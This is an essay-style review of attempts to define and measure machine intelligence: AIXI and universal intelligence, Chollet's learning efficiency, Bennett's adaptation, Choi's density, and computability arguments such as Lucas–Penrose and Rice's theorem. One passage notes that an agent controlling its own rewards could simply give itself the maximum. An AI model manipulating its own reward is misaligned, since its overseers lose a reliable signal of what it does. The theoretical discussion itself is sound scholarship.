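Changing the machine can alter the weights only by a limited factor, because any universal machine can run a translator for any other. If the translator is c bits long, switching machines adds at most c bits to an environment's shortest program, so no weight falls by more than a factor of 2^c. But a small c is enough to reverse a ranking. A factor of 2³, or 8, reverses it in the example, and a 100-bit translator would allow a factor of about 10^30. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the ranking can change, but expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine is simple.

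Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the effect can be about as large as the scale allows. Their main construction has three steps:

1. Choose any computable way of behaving, such as doing nothing.
2. Describe an environment that runs normally while the agent behaves this way, but pays no reward ever again once the agent does anything else.
3. Choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program, so that it gets nearly all the weight.

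An AIXI built on that machine does nothing. If the designer sets the threshold at 0.01, AIXI expects a reward of less than 0.01 from any other action. It stays idle as long as it expects more than that from idleness. It never discovers its mistake, because an idle agent makes the same observations whether or not the punishment is real.

On a test that uses an ordinary machine, AIXI can therefore score close to the minimum. Conversely, for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory", though it may still serve as a gold standard.

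Pure prediction doesn't have this problem. The prediction method inside AIXI, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s, makes a limited number of mistakes on any computable sequence of 0s and 1s. The limit is a multiple of the length of the shortest program for the sequence, and changing the machine raises it only by a constant. A predictor sees the right answer after every guess, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it took. Researchers can make an agent explore more, which removes the dependence on the machine in the long run. But Leike and Hutter warn that such an agent has to try actions that, according to its own predictions, are very likely to be harmful or dangerous.

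Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural. Allowing only natural machines would exclude them, but nobody has a satisfactory test for naturalness. One proposed test requires short translators in both directions between the chosen machine and a standard one. With a threshold of 0.01, the machine that makes AIXI idle needs at most 7 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs, so it easily passes in that direction. Someone would also have to choose the standard machine. Markus Müller tried to find natural machines by studying how easily universal machines imitate one another, but found that the calculation has no stable answer.

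A more modest idea is to fix one point on the scale. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) suggests choosing symmetric weights, so that an agent that acts at random scores exactly one half. One way is to pair every environment with a mirror image in which high and low rewards are swapped. An agent that ignores its rewards would then also score one half, so an agent that does nothing could no longer score near the top. But many sets of weights are symmetric, and different sets can give the same learning agent different scores.

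### No free lunch

Favouring simple environments means assuming that simple patterns are common. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready developed in the 1990s, show why a learner needs some such assumption. Suppose a learner has seen the labels of some points and must predict the labels, 0 or 1, of two more. There are four ways to label the two new points. The table gives the number of correct labels for each prediction.

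| Prediction | Truth is 0, 0 | Truth is 0, 1 | Truth is 1, 0 | Truth is 1, 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose two points have yet to be labelled 0 or 1, and all four possible labellings are equally likely. Any prediction then gets one of the two labels right on average, the same as tossing a coin. The labels already seen don't help, because all four labellings are compatible with them. Even if the last thousand labels were all 0, a learner that expects more 0s has no advantage over one that expects 1s.

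Some critics concluded from the no-free-lunch theorem that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem assumes all possibilities are equally likely, and their measure doesn't. For example, suppose that after a long run of 0s, the labelling 0, 0 has a weight of 1/2, the labelling 1, 1 has 1/4, and the two mixed labellings have 1/8 each. Predicting 0, 0 then gets 1.25 labels right on average, a mixed prediction gets 1, and predicting 1, 1 gets 0.75.

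The advantage of predicting 0, 0 comes entirely from the weights. If 0, 0 and 1, 1 swapped weights, predicting 1, 1 would be best by the same margin. Weighting by simplicity therefore avoids the theorem only by assuming that the world is simple by the reference machine's standard. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

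A universal measure of intelligence has to give some computable environments more weight than others. There are infinitely many of them, so equal weights would have to be zero or else add up to infinity.

An agent such as AIXI, which gives more weight to simpler environments, can do worse than one that starts with knowledge of its surroundings. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a self-driving car. A system that starts with a good deal of knowledge about roads would drive better on Earth than AIXI, though it would do worse in environments that have nothing to do with driving. Hutter had proved that no agent does better than AIXI in one environment without doing worse in another. Leike and Hutter later showed that this is true of every agent, because for any agent there is an environment that rewards exactly the choices it makes.

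### Estimating a score that nobody can calculate

Even with an agreed reference machine, nobody could calculate an agent's exact score. The sum has infinitely many terms, and no program can compute K in every case. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires ruling out all the shorter ones, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop.

Legg and Hutter compare defining intelligence to defining a random sequence as one without any regularity. Nobody can check for every possible regularity, so statisticians apply many tests and accept that a sequence that passes them may still contain a pattern. If they defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could build a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter argue that it is better to keep the ideal definition and improve the tests.

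A tester can estimate an agent's universal intelligence score without calculating K, the length of the shortest program that describes an environment. If the tester writes programs by tossing a coin for each bit, a given 5-bit program comes up on average once in 32 tries and a given 10-bit program once in 1,024. Simple environments therefore turn up more often, and the tester doesn't have to weight them. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a prototype on this principle and used it to compare several learning agents. Such a test has to cut off programs that run too long, so it only approximates the ideal measure.

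Another approach replaces K with a measure of complexity that also counts running time and that a computer can calculate. José Hernández-Orallo used one in the C-Test, a set of letter puzzles. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and its next letter is m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12, and its next letter is g, because it alternates between a, z, y, x and a, c, e, g. The tester knows these figures before anyone sits the test, and can use them to predict that people will find the second puzzle harder. Legg and Hutter report that the results for people were "intuitively reasonable". The C-Test comes closer than most intelligence tests to what Michell wanted, a difficulty that researchers can calculate from the question itself.

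An agent can also score close to AIXI without doing its calculations. Leike and Hutter point out that it could follow a table of AIXI's first moves, if the table were long enough that later rewards hardly mattered. Nobody could fill in the table, because that would take AIXI's own calculation. Legg and Hutter would call such an agent intelligent if it existed, and they say the same about Block's machine of stored replies.

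### An agent outside its world

AIXI exchanges inputs and outputs with its environment, but nothing in the environment can damage it. Real brains and computers are physical parts of their environment, so they can overheat or break. AIXI's hypotheses cover only computable environments, and AIXI is not computable, so none of those environments contains AIXI. It therefore cannot represent the fact that dropping a weight on a certain computer would end its own reasoning.

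In *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, Bennett (2022) compares the separation of software from the machine that runs it to Descartes' separation of mind and body. Bennett distinguishes the software, the interpreter that runs it and the world in which it succeeds or fails. Success depends on all three, so a claim about the software alone is incomplete. A chess program that is excellent on a fast computer may lose every game on time on a slow one. Bennett argues that this separation causes AIXI's dependence on the reference machine, and proposes treating mind, body and surroundings as a single system. The diagnosis is only partly convincing, because someone who rates the whole system still has to choose which tasks to count and how to describe them.

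A related difficulty is whether rewards should come from inside the agent, as pain and pleasure arise inside the human body. Legg and Hutter point out that an agent with full control of its rewards could give itself the maximum, much as a person might take drugs. They suggest that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and issues the rewards.

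These are reasons to doubt that theorems about AIXI apply to real machines. They support the claim that AIXI theory is useless for predicting such machines, but they don't show that a theory of agents inside their environments is impossible.

### Whether real numbers are a rich enough scale

Universal intelligence is a real number calculated from rewards that are also real numbers. Samuel Alexander argues in *The Archimedean trap* (2020) that real numbers may be the wrong kind of number for measuring either intelligence or reward.

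Suppose there could be an endless series of AI systems, each significantly more intelligent than the last, and another system, Y, that was significantly more intelligent than all of them. If intelligence is scored with real numbers and a significant difference always means at least one unit, the scores in the series will eventually pass any number, including Y's score. No assignment of real numbers can then score Y above the whole series. Shrinking gaps would preserve the order, with scores of 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on for the series and 1 for Y. But the later systems would then look almost equal, even though each is significantly more intelligent than the one before.

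The running times of programs, for example, have this structure. A program whose time grows as n² eventually falls behind one whose time grows as n, an n³ program falls behind an n² program, and so on. A program whose time grows as 2^n eventually falls behind all of these. Alexander says only that machine intelligence is plausibly similar.

The argument about rewards is that a large finite reward cannot always replace an infinite one. In one example, an agent has two buttons. The red one always gives a reward of 1. The blue one gives an infinite reward on presses 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling each time, and nothing on the others. Blue is always the better choice, however long the wait for the next reward. But if a designer replaces the infinite reward with a million, red becomes better once the wait is longer than a million presses. Doctors face a version of this problem when they program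 an AI system to plan cancer treatment, because they have to give a patient's death some finite penalty.

The argument about measuring intelligence depends on an endless series of systems. Anyone can score a finite list of systems 1, 2, 3 and so on, and forecasters only ever deal with finitely many. Alexander proposes using a richer kind of number, such as John Conway's surreal numbers, which include infinite quantities. If the argument is right, a theory of intelligence needs a different scale but could still be quantitative.

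### Goertzel's doubt about reward

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel once proposed a definition of intelligence much like Legg and Hutter's. In *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?* (2012), he accepts that prediction and reward matter a great deal to humans and animals, but doubts that they characterise minds far above the human level. Such minds might not experience time as linear, which would make prediction less central, and a fixation on reward might belong to an early stage of life under scarcity.

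Goertzel admits that this is speculation, and speculation about unknown minds is weak evidence against a formula. A commenter, Matt Mahoney, offered evolution, humanity and the internet as existing examples. Each exceeds a single brain in knowledge and computing power, yet none, except possibly evolution, appears to seek reward. Defenders can reply that the formula only requires that someone can score a system's results, whether or not the system seeks reward. Even so, it isn't obvious what would count as the internet's actions or as a high score for humanity.

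Goertzel also complained that the theory is beautiful mathematics but explains little about human intelligence, and that attempts to scale it down had worked only on very simple problems. Agents that approximate AIXI have since handled more games, but developers built today's leading AI systems by other methods. Several researchers have proposed measures closer to what such systems do.

### Chollet's learning efficiency

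*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) separates intelligence from skill. A developer can give a machine almost any skill by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data, so high skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a chosen range of tasks, allowing for what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how much the tasks differ from what it practiced.

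That last difference has an exact definition:

generalisation difficulty = H(solution, given the training solution) / H(solution)

H is the same quantity as K. The training solution is the shortest program that performs perfectly during practice, and the solution is the shortest program that does well enough on the real task. If the solution is 1,000 bits long and producing it from the training solution takes another 300 bits, the difficulty is 300/1,000, or 0.3. If the training solution already does well enough on the real task, the difficulty is 0. The full measure divides this difficulty by the system's prior knowledge plus its experience, then averages over tasks and ways of practising. If two systems reach the same skill from the same prior knowledge, the one that needed less practice counts as more intelligent.

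Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's universal scale, considers the value of each task subjective, and recommends choosing tasks that matter to people. Like Goldfeder and colleagues, Chollet regards human intelligence as specialised. For example, people can find nearly the shortest route through a few towns, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest town. Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness, which helps with running, swimming and climbing but would not help on Venus. Chollet is therefore open that the weighting of tasks is not neutral, but also gives up the claim to cover every intelligent system.

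The formula has the same problem of calculating K, so researchers use puzzles instead. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) places AI systems in unfamiliar game-like environments and compares the number of moves they need with the number human players need. It deliberately combines data, time, computing power and risk into this one measure, so a system that takes ten moves and a day of computing beats one that takes twelve moves and a second of computing. This choice matters in practice because systems with similar accuracy on earlier puzzles of this kind differed in efficiency more than a thousandfold, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

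*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that such a test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to learning efficiency, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence. That view seems fair. Researchers can settle the objection about puzzles by checking whether systems that learn these games quickly also learn other things quickly.

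### Bennett's account of adaptation

Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, argues that Chollet's measure has the same flaw as Legg and Hutter's, because both are based on the length of programs and leave out the body that runs the software. Under Bennett's alternative, system A is more adaptable than system B if A can complete every task that B can, and more. For example, a robot that can cook, clean and drive is more adaptable than one that can only cook and clean.

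This comparison needs no weights, but it leaves many pairs of systems unranked. A robot that cooks and cleans ranks neither above nor below one that cleans and drives. Pluralists could accept most of this, since it compares two systems only when one can do everything the other can.

When several rules fit the examples so far, AIXI favours the one with the shortest program, while Bennett's account of learning favours the "weakest", which rules out the fewest possibilities. Suppose a lock accepts 2, 4 and 8 and rejects 3 and 7, and the only fitting rules a learner can state are "even numbers" and "powers of two". From 1 to 100 there are 50 even numbers and 7 powers of two, so Bennett's learner would choose "even numbers", even if "powers of two" were shorter to write in its language.

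Bennett proves that choosing the weakest rule is necessary and sufficient for the best performance within this framework, and that choosing the shortest is neither. Bennett reports that in experiments with binary arithmetic, choosing the weakest rule raised the rate of successful generalisation by 110 to 500 per cent compared with choosing the shortest. This is a real prediction, because the theory picks out the better rule before anyone tests it on new cases. But the prediction depends on which rules the learner can state. If the learner in the example could also state "every number except 3 and 7", that rule would be weaker than both of the others. The experiments also used only arithmetic on short strings of bits, which is far from a general test.

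### Choi's intelligence density

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, starts from the difference between memorising answers and having a rule for producing them. The measure is

intelligence density = log₂ N / C

where N is the number of independent outputs a system can produce and C is the length in bits of its complete description. Outputs are independent if knowing one is no help in predicting another.

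A table of the 100 products of single-digit numbers, at about 7 bits each, takes 700 bits. Its density is log₂ 100 / 700, or about 0.01. A table of 10,000 products at the same 7 bits each has a density of about 0.0002, because its length grows much faster than the logarithm of the number of outputs. The multiplication method that children learn takes about 800 bits, including the small table, and works for numbers of any length. Its density for n-digit numbers is about 6.6n / 800, which is 0.8 for 100 digits and 8 for 1,000. Choi says that a system "knows" a subject if its density grows without limit in this way, and memorises it if the density shrinks towards zero. Block's machine, with an entry for every 100-word conversation, would have a density of about 10^−400.

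The measure does less well at ranking systems that aren't lookup tables. A single logic gate has a density of 0.25, while a human brain, which Choi puts at about 10^14 bits, has a density of less than a hundred-billionth at multiplying 100-digit numbers. Choi answers that low density comes with breadth, and that growth matters more than the value at any one size. But growth is a yes-or-no test that an addition program, a chess engine, a large language model and a human brain all pass, so it doesn't show how these systems differ, which is what forecasters want to know.

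Density also does not measure whether the outputs are correct. Choi treats correctness as a separate question for each subject, and concedes that a truly random source technically meets the criterion. Choi leaves the comparison with human judgements of intelligence to future experiments.

### Scoring and predicting

Calculating universal intelligence requires knowing how much reward an agent earns in each environment. The formula combines those rewards but can't be used to predict them from the agent's design. A high score implies good results in most simple environments but almost nothing about any particular complex task. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, an agent that went from no reward at chess to the full reward would raise its score by 2^(−1000), a change in the 302nd decimal place.

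The other measures also do more scoring than predicting, though each supports a narrower kind of forecast.

| Measure | What it provides | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | One number for every agent, once someone fixes the reference machine | Good results in simple environments for agents with high scores |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | A number for a chosen range of tasks | Quick learning of new tasks in that range, if the test tasks represent it |
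| Bennett's adaptation | An order that leaves many pairs unranked | Which of several rules will work best on new cases |
| Choi's intelligence density | A ratio, and a verdict on whether a system knows or memorises | Success beyond the stored answers, once someone has identified the system's rule |

The forecasts in the last two rows come from knowledge of the system's inner workings. Someone who has found the multiplication rule inside a machine can predict without the density that it will handle longer numbers.

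### The comparison with Carnot's engine

Defenders of universal intelligence can reply that an ideal may guide a theory even if nobody can build it. Carnot's heat engine is the best precedent. It has no friction and runs infinitely slowly, so it would be useless in a mine. But it sets a limit on the share of heat that any engine can turn into work. In modern terms,

highest possible efficiency = 1 − T(cold) / T(hot)

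where the temperatures are those of the surroundings and the steam, in kelvin. With steam at 450 kelvin and surroundings at 300, the limit is one third. If a real engine working between those temperatures turns 20 per cent of its heat into work, its designers know that it achieves three fifths of what is possible. They also know that steam at 600 kelvin would raise the limit to one half.

AIXI resembles Carnot's engine in some ways. It marks the upper end of a scale, and the limit on Solomonoff induction's prediction errors is a general, quantitative result about an ideal learner. Ngo does not count AIXI as a simple theory of intelligence, but an ideal could be useful without being simple.

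AIXI is harder to use in practice than Carnot's limit. Engineers can calculate Carnot's limit from two thermometer readings, but they have no similar way to find out how far a real AI system falls short of AIXI. Estimates from random programs might partly solve this problem. The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem, because changing it can turn the best possible agent into nearly the worst. Carnot's limit, by contrast, is the same for steam, air and alcohol vapour, which is why Thomson could base a temperature scale on it.

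Universal intelligence therefore disproves the claim that an exact and fully general definition of intelligence is impossible. To show that such theories are also useful for predicting real systems, researchers would still need independent grounds for choosing a reference machine and a way to work out an agent's rewards from how it is built.

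## What the theory of computation rules out

To work out an agent's rewards from its design, someone has to predict what its program will do. Computability theory contains proofs that no single method can do this for every program, just as no method can always compute K. Supporters of the No Model View can draw on such proofs for four different claims:

- human intelligence exceeds anything that a Turing machine can do;
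- no procedure can tell which programs are intelligent;
- nobody can predict some kinds of behaviour faster than by running the program that produces them;
- nobody can feasibly infer a model of a mind from its behaviour.

Each claim needs its own argument, and accepting one doesn't commit anyone to the others.

### Gödel's theorem and the human mind

A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. It is consistent if the rules never lead to a contradiction. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent system capable of simple arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unproved. For any such system S, he constructed a sentence G that in effect reads "S does not prove this sentence". If S proved G, it could also prove that it had done so, which would contradict G and make S inconsistent. A consistent S therefore doesn't prove G, which is what G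 states, so G is true.

Landgrebe and Smith argue against machine intelligence from physics, but the philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used only logic:

1. Any machine that produces arithmetical truths by fixed rules corresponds to a formal system S.
2. If S is consistent, the machine can't produce the sentence G.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
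4. So the machine is not a complete model of that person's mind.

An engineer could add G to the machine's axioms, but this would create a new system with a new Gödel sentence. Adding a rule that keeps generating such sentences wouldn't help, because the system with the rule included also has a Gödel sentence. Lucas grants that machines may do most arithmetic far better than people, but his argument needs only one thing that a mind can do and a given machine can't.

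The standard objection to step 3 is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if S is consistent*, which the machine can prove too. A person does better than the machine only by knowing that S is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* calls it "highly implausible" that people can always see whether a system is consistent, and reports a wide consensus that such arguments fail. Even experts can be wrong about consistency. In 1932 Alonzo Church suggested that his own system would be exempt from Gödel's results, but Stephen Kleene and Barkley Rosser later proved that the system was inconsistent.

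Lucas admitted in 1961 that there is no absolute proof of a machine's consistency. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* describes several of his answers to this problem. One is that people's contradictions are mistakes rather than policies, because people try to get rid of the contradictions they notice in their beliefs. Another is that people may have to assume their own consistency to think at all, though that wouldn't make the assumption true. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) traces to Turing the underlying worry that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound.

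Other critics argued that people have the same limitation as machines. C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas can't assert this sentence without contradicting himself, though everyone else can see that it is true. Nobody concludes from this that Lucas has a different kind of mind from other people. Paul Benacerraf pointed out that a person might be a Turing machine too complicated for anyone to work out its Gödel sentence.

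The physicist Roger Penrose published a more elaborate version of the argument in 1994:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all of a mathematician's reasoning.
2. The mathematician knows that this reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption made in step 1.
3. The mathematician therefore knows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
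4. But F′ can't prove its own Gödel sentence, even though it is supposed to capture everything the mathematician can work out from that assumption.
5. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures the mathematician's reasoning.

David Chalmers considers step 2 the weakest, and argues that the claim to know one's own soundness leads to a contradiction. The history of mathematics also gives reason to doubt step 2. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found the error until 1890. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct such mistakes, and that only their "unassailable" beliefs need to be sound. Critics answered that it is then unclear which beliefs are unassailable.

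Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, gives a different objection to the argument. Gödel showed that arithmetic can't prove one particular formula expressing its own consistency, and people often conclude that it can't prove its consistency at all. Artemov replaces the formula with an infinite list of statements: 0 is not the code of a proof of a contradiction, 1 is not, and so on. A single finite proof within arithmetic shows that a certain procedure will produce a proof of every statement on the list. In this sense arithmetic can verify its own consistency, and Artemov concludes that the Lucas–Penrose argument fails. One could doubt that the list captures everything "consistency" means, but the objection to step 3 of Lucas's argument doesn't depend on whether it does.

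Gödel concluded, more carefully, that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that nobody can ever solve. He believed the mind does surpass machines, but accepted that his theorems are consistent with both possibilities.

Physics also gives a positive reason to doubt that minds can compute more than Turing machines. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that quantum mechanics seems to describe every physical system, that a quantum computer could simulate any of them, and that an ordinary computer could simulate the quantum computer, though far more slowly. If so, a Turing machine can compute anything that a brain can. Fox treats this as a postulate about nature, not a theorem. Penrose would reject it because he has argued that consciousness depends on undiscovered physics.

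Even if Lucas were right, his argument would not limit theories of AI systems, because those systems run on ordinary computers. It also would not rule out a theory that describes human minds without treating them as Turing machines.

### Rice's theorem and the checker for intelligence

The argument that no procedure can recognise intelligent programs starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. If a checker could do this for every program, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on itself, then runs for ever if the checker answers "stops" and stops if the checker answers "runs for ever". The checker would be wrong about this program, so no such checker can exist.

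In 1953 Henry Rice extended this to almost everything that people might want to know about a program's results. As the Open Logic Project's *Rice’s Theorem* explains, no procedure can decide whether a program computes a function of a given kind, unless every program does or none does. Applied to intelligence, the proof supposes that a checker can recognise every program that gives intelligent answers. Let C be one such program. Someone who wants to know whether another program, P, ever stops can then do the following:

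1. Write a program Q that first runs P, ignores the result, and then answers questions exactly as C would.
2. If P stops, Q gives the same answers as C, so Q is intelligent.
3. If P runs for ever, Q never answers anything, so Q is not intelligent.
4. Run the checker on Q. Its verdict reveals whether P stops.

The checker for intelligence would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

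Fox found a gap in this argument. Step 2 counts Q as intelligent even if P takes a billion years to stop. Rice's theorem covers only what Fox calls semantic traits, which depend just on the answers a program gives. It doesn't cover syntactic traits, which also depend on how the program produces those answers. For example, having exactly 12 states is a syntactic trait of a Turing machine, and anyone can check it by counting.

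Fox suspects that intelligence is syntactic because it has something to do with speed. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, people would probably have thought it less intelligent. Any trait that includes a time limit is syntactic, because a programmer can make a program exceed the limit by adding useless loops, without changing its answers. Fox makes the same point about morality, since a self-driving bus that deliberates too long in an emergency may cause the worst outcome by default. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that nobody could decide whether an arbitrary machine is intelligent or safely contained. Fox concludes that Rice's theorem doesn't establish this, and that both questions remain open.

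However, a time limit doesn't guarantee that a checker exists. Asperti (2008), in *The intensional content of Rice's theorem*, proved a version of the theorem for traits that programs share whenever they have the same results and similar running times. It follows that no procedure can always determine whether a program's running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

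Even an exact time limit may not make intelligence checkable. Suppose an intelligent program must answer every question well and in time, however long the question is. A version of Q could first run P for one step per letter of the question, then answer with nonsense if P has stopped and copy C if it hasn't. If the limit leaves room for these extra steps, Q is intelligent by this definition exactly when P never stops, so a program that could check for intelligence would again solve the halting problem.

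The proof no longer works if the questions have a maximum length as well as a time limit. A checker could then, in principle, ask every question and wait for the answers, though there would be far too many to finish in a practical amount of time.

These theorems rule out only a checker that works for every possible program. Programmers can still prove things about particular programs, and can often show that one will stop, for example because it counts down from ten to zero. A theory of intelligence could likewise cover people, animals and the AI systems that developers build without being able to classify Q, which was constructed only for a proof. The undecidability argument therefore supports the impossibility claim only for a theory that must give a correct verdict on every program.

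### Irreducible computation

The contrary program also rules out a predictor that is always right and always finishes before the program it predicts. A contrary program could run such a predictor on itself and then output something other than the prediction.

Stephen Wolfram has argued since the 1980s that many ordinary-looking processes also have no shortcut, a property he calls computational irreducibility. Finding the state of an irreducible process after a million steps takes about as much work as carrying out all million steps. By contrast, the last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the cycle 7, 9, 3, 1, so anyone can tell that the millionth power ends in 1 without doing a million multiplications.

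Wolfram's best-known candidate is Rule 30, which starts with a row of white cells and a single black one. A cell in the next row is black if exactly one of these statements is true of the row above:

- the cell's left neighbour is black;
- the cell itself or its right neighbour is black, or both are.

The centre column of the cellular automaton Rule 30 begins black, black, white, black, black, and soon looks random. By 2019 nobody had proved that there is no shortcut for computing its distant cells, and Wolfram offered a prize that year for settling the question.

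If brains are irreducible in this way, no theory could predict a person's exact thoughts without doing roughly as much computing as the brain. That would rule out one kind of prediction, but other kinds are still easy in Rule 30. For example, about half the cells in long stretches of the centre column are black, so it is reasonable to expect about 500 black cells in the next 1,000.

### Blum's speedup theorem

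Manuel Blum's speedup theorem of 1967 is almost the opposite of a limit on prediction, though people sometimes cite it as another one. Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program. For any speed-up, such as from t steps to log₂ t steps, there is a problem for which every program can be replaced by another that is at least that much faster on all but finitely many inputs. If one program takes 2^1,024 steps on a large enough input, a second takes at most 1,024, and a third takes at most 10.

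Some problems have no best possible speed, which would be awkward for a theory that scored a system by comparing its speed with the best possible. Blum later proved that, for large enough speed-ups, no general procedure can find the faster programs. But he designed these problems to prove the speed-up theorem, and the speed-up may begin only with inputs larger than anyone will ever use. People can also still time two existing programs and predict which will finish first on similar inputs.

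### Predicting a chess player's moves and results

An outcome can be much easier to predict than the steps that lead to it. Someone who plays chess against a much stronger opponent can't predict each of the opponent's moves, because if they could, they could play those moves themselves and would be just as strong. But they can be almost certain that they will lose. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point in 2008 with Garry Kasparov as the example.

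Chess ratings even make the prediction quantitative. Under the system that Arpad Elo devised, a player with rating A who meets an opponent with rating B has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. If a grandmaster rated 2800 plays a club player rated 2000, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−2)), or about 0.99. The grandmaster should score about 99 points in 100 games. With a gap of 400 points the expected score is about 0.91. The formula is only approximate, especially when the gap is large, but it predicts games between people who have never met, and using it requires no understanding of how either of them thinks.

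*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey, lists the unpredictability of superhuman AI among its results and raises the question of how to define "superhuman". The chess example suggests a second question, about what exactly is unpredictable, because a person can predict that a superhuman chess program will beat them without predicting its moves.

This kind of prediction requires knowing the player's goal and having past results from the same game. Both requirements are easy to meet in chess. But a chess rating doesn't predict results at poker, and if developers don't know what an AI system is trying to achieve, knowing that it is highly capable doesn't help them predict which outcome it will bring about. Irreducibility therefore rules out less than it seems to, but chess ratings are still far from a general theory of intelligence.

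### Turing's Wager

The arguments so far allow an observer to know the program, but people who study minds often have only the behaviour. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing described a small program on the Manchester computer that used 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict its answer to a number they hadn't tried.

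There are 10^16 sixteen-digit strings. Someone who tried one every two seconds for a thousand years, the period that Turing suggested as reasonable, would see about 16 billion replies, covering fewer than two in every million strings. If the program scrambled its numbers well, those replies would give almost no clue to the replies for untried strings.

Later writers applied the wager to the brain, arguing that a brain is far more complicated than Turing's program, so inferring a detailed mathematical model of it should take even longer. Turing himself made the wager to answer critics who had argued that people can't be machines because no set of laws describes everything they do. He replied that failing to find such laws by observation doesn't show there are none, since the Manchester program followed exact rules that no observer would find.

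The step from the program to the brain is doubtful. Even a short program can be hard to predict if it gives unrelated replies to similar numbers, so the difficulty doesn't come from complexity. People usually react in similar ways to similar situations, so their behaviour reveals more about unseen cases. Neuroscientists can also look inside the brain, whereas Turing's challenge didn't allow anyone to look inside the program. The challenge shows that behaviour can be too little to go on, but it doesn't show that this is true of human beings.

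### The Ingenia theorem and Guerzhoy's objection

Some cognitive scientists have tried to replace the wager with a proof. Against Professional Philosophy's *intractability in cognitive science further problems for mechanism* (2025) describes work by Patricia Rich and colleagues, who argue that inferring mental processes from behaviour would remain hard even with complete, error-free data. Three of the same researchers contributed to a related theorem about building AI, presented in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024). The theorem concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

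Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit, that behaves at least slightly like a person. In a situation s, some set of behaviours B(s) counts as human-like, out of a larger set B of all possible behaviours. The program must satisfy

probability that A's behaviour is in B(s) ≥ |B(s)| / |B| + ε(n)

where |B| is the number of behaviours in B, and n measures how complicated the situations are. For example, if 2 out of 10 possible behaviours are human-like, a random choice is right 20 per cent of the time, and A has to do better than that by a margin of ε(n). The margin may shrink as situations grow more complicated, but no faster than one over some fixed power of n. Dr. Ingenia's method may also fail most of the time, as long as its chance of success doesn't shrink faster than that either.

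Van Rooij and colleagues call their result the Ingenia theorem: the task is intractable, meaning that the time and data it requires soon become astronomical as n grows. Their proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives random examples of strings of n bits, each with the label 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. Shuichi Hirahara had shown that telling these two cases apart is intractable. The proof then has four steps:

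1. Suppose that a fast method could do Dr. Ingenia's task.
2. Give the method examples from the puzzle, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh examples. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, conclude that a perfect program exists. If not, conclude that none does.

The fast method would make it possible to solve an intractable puzzle quickly, so the method can't exist. This conclusion also relies on the widely accepted but unproved assumption that the hardest problems in a large class known as NP can't be solved quickly.

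Guerzhoy (2024) objects to step 2 in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. The method only had to learn from human behaviour, and the puzzle's examples may look nothing like it. Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, records of people playing chess consist almost entirely of legal moves. Van Rooij and colleagues require that a computer can generate the examples quickly, but Guerzhoy points out that this still allows examples no human would produce.

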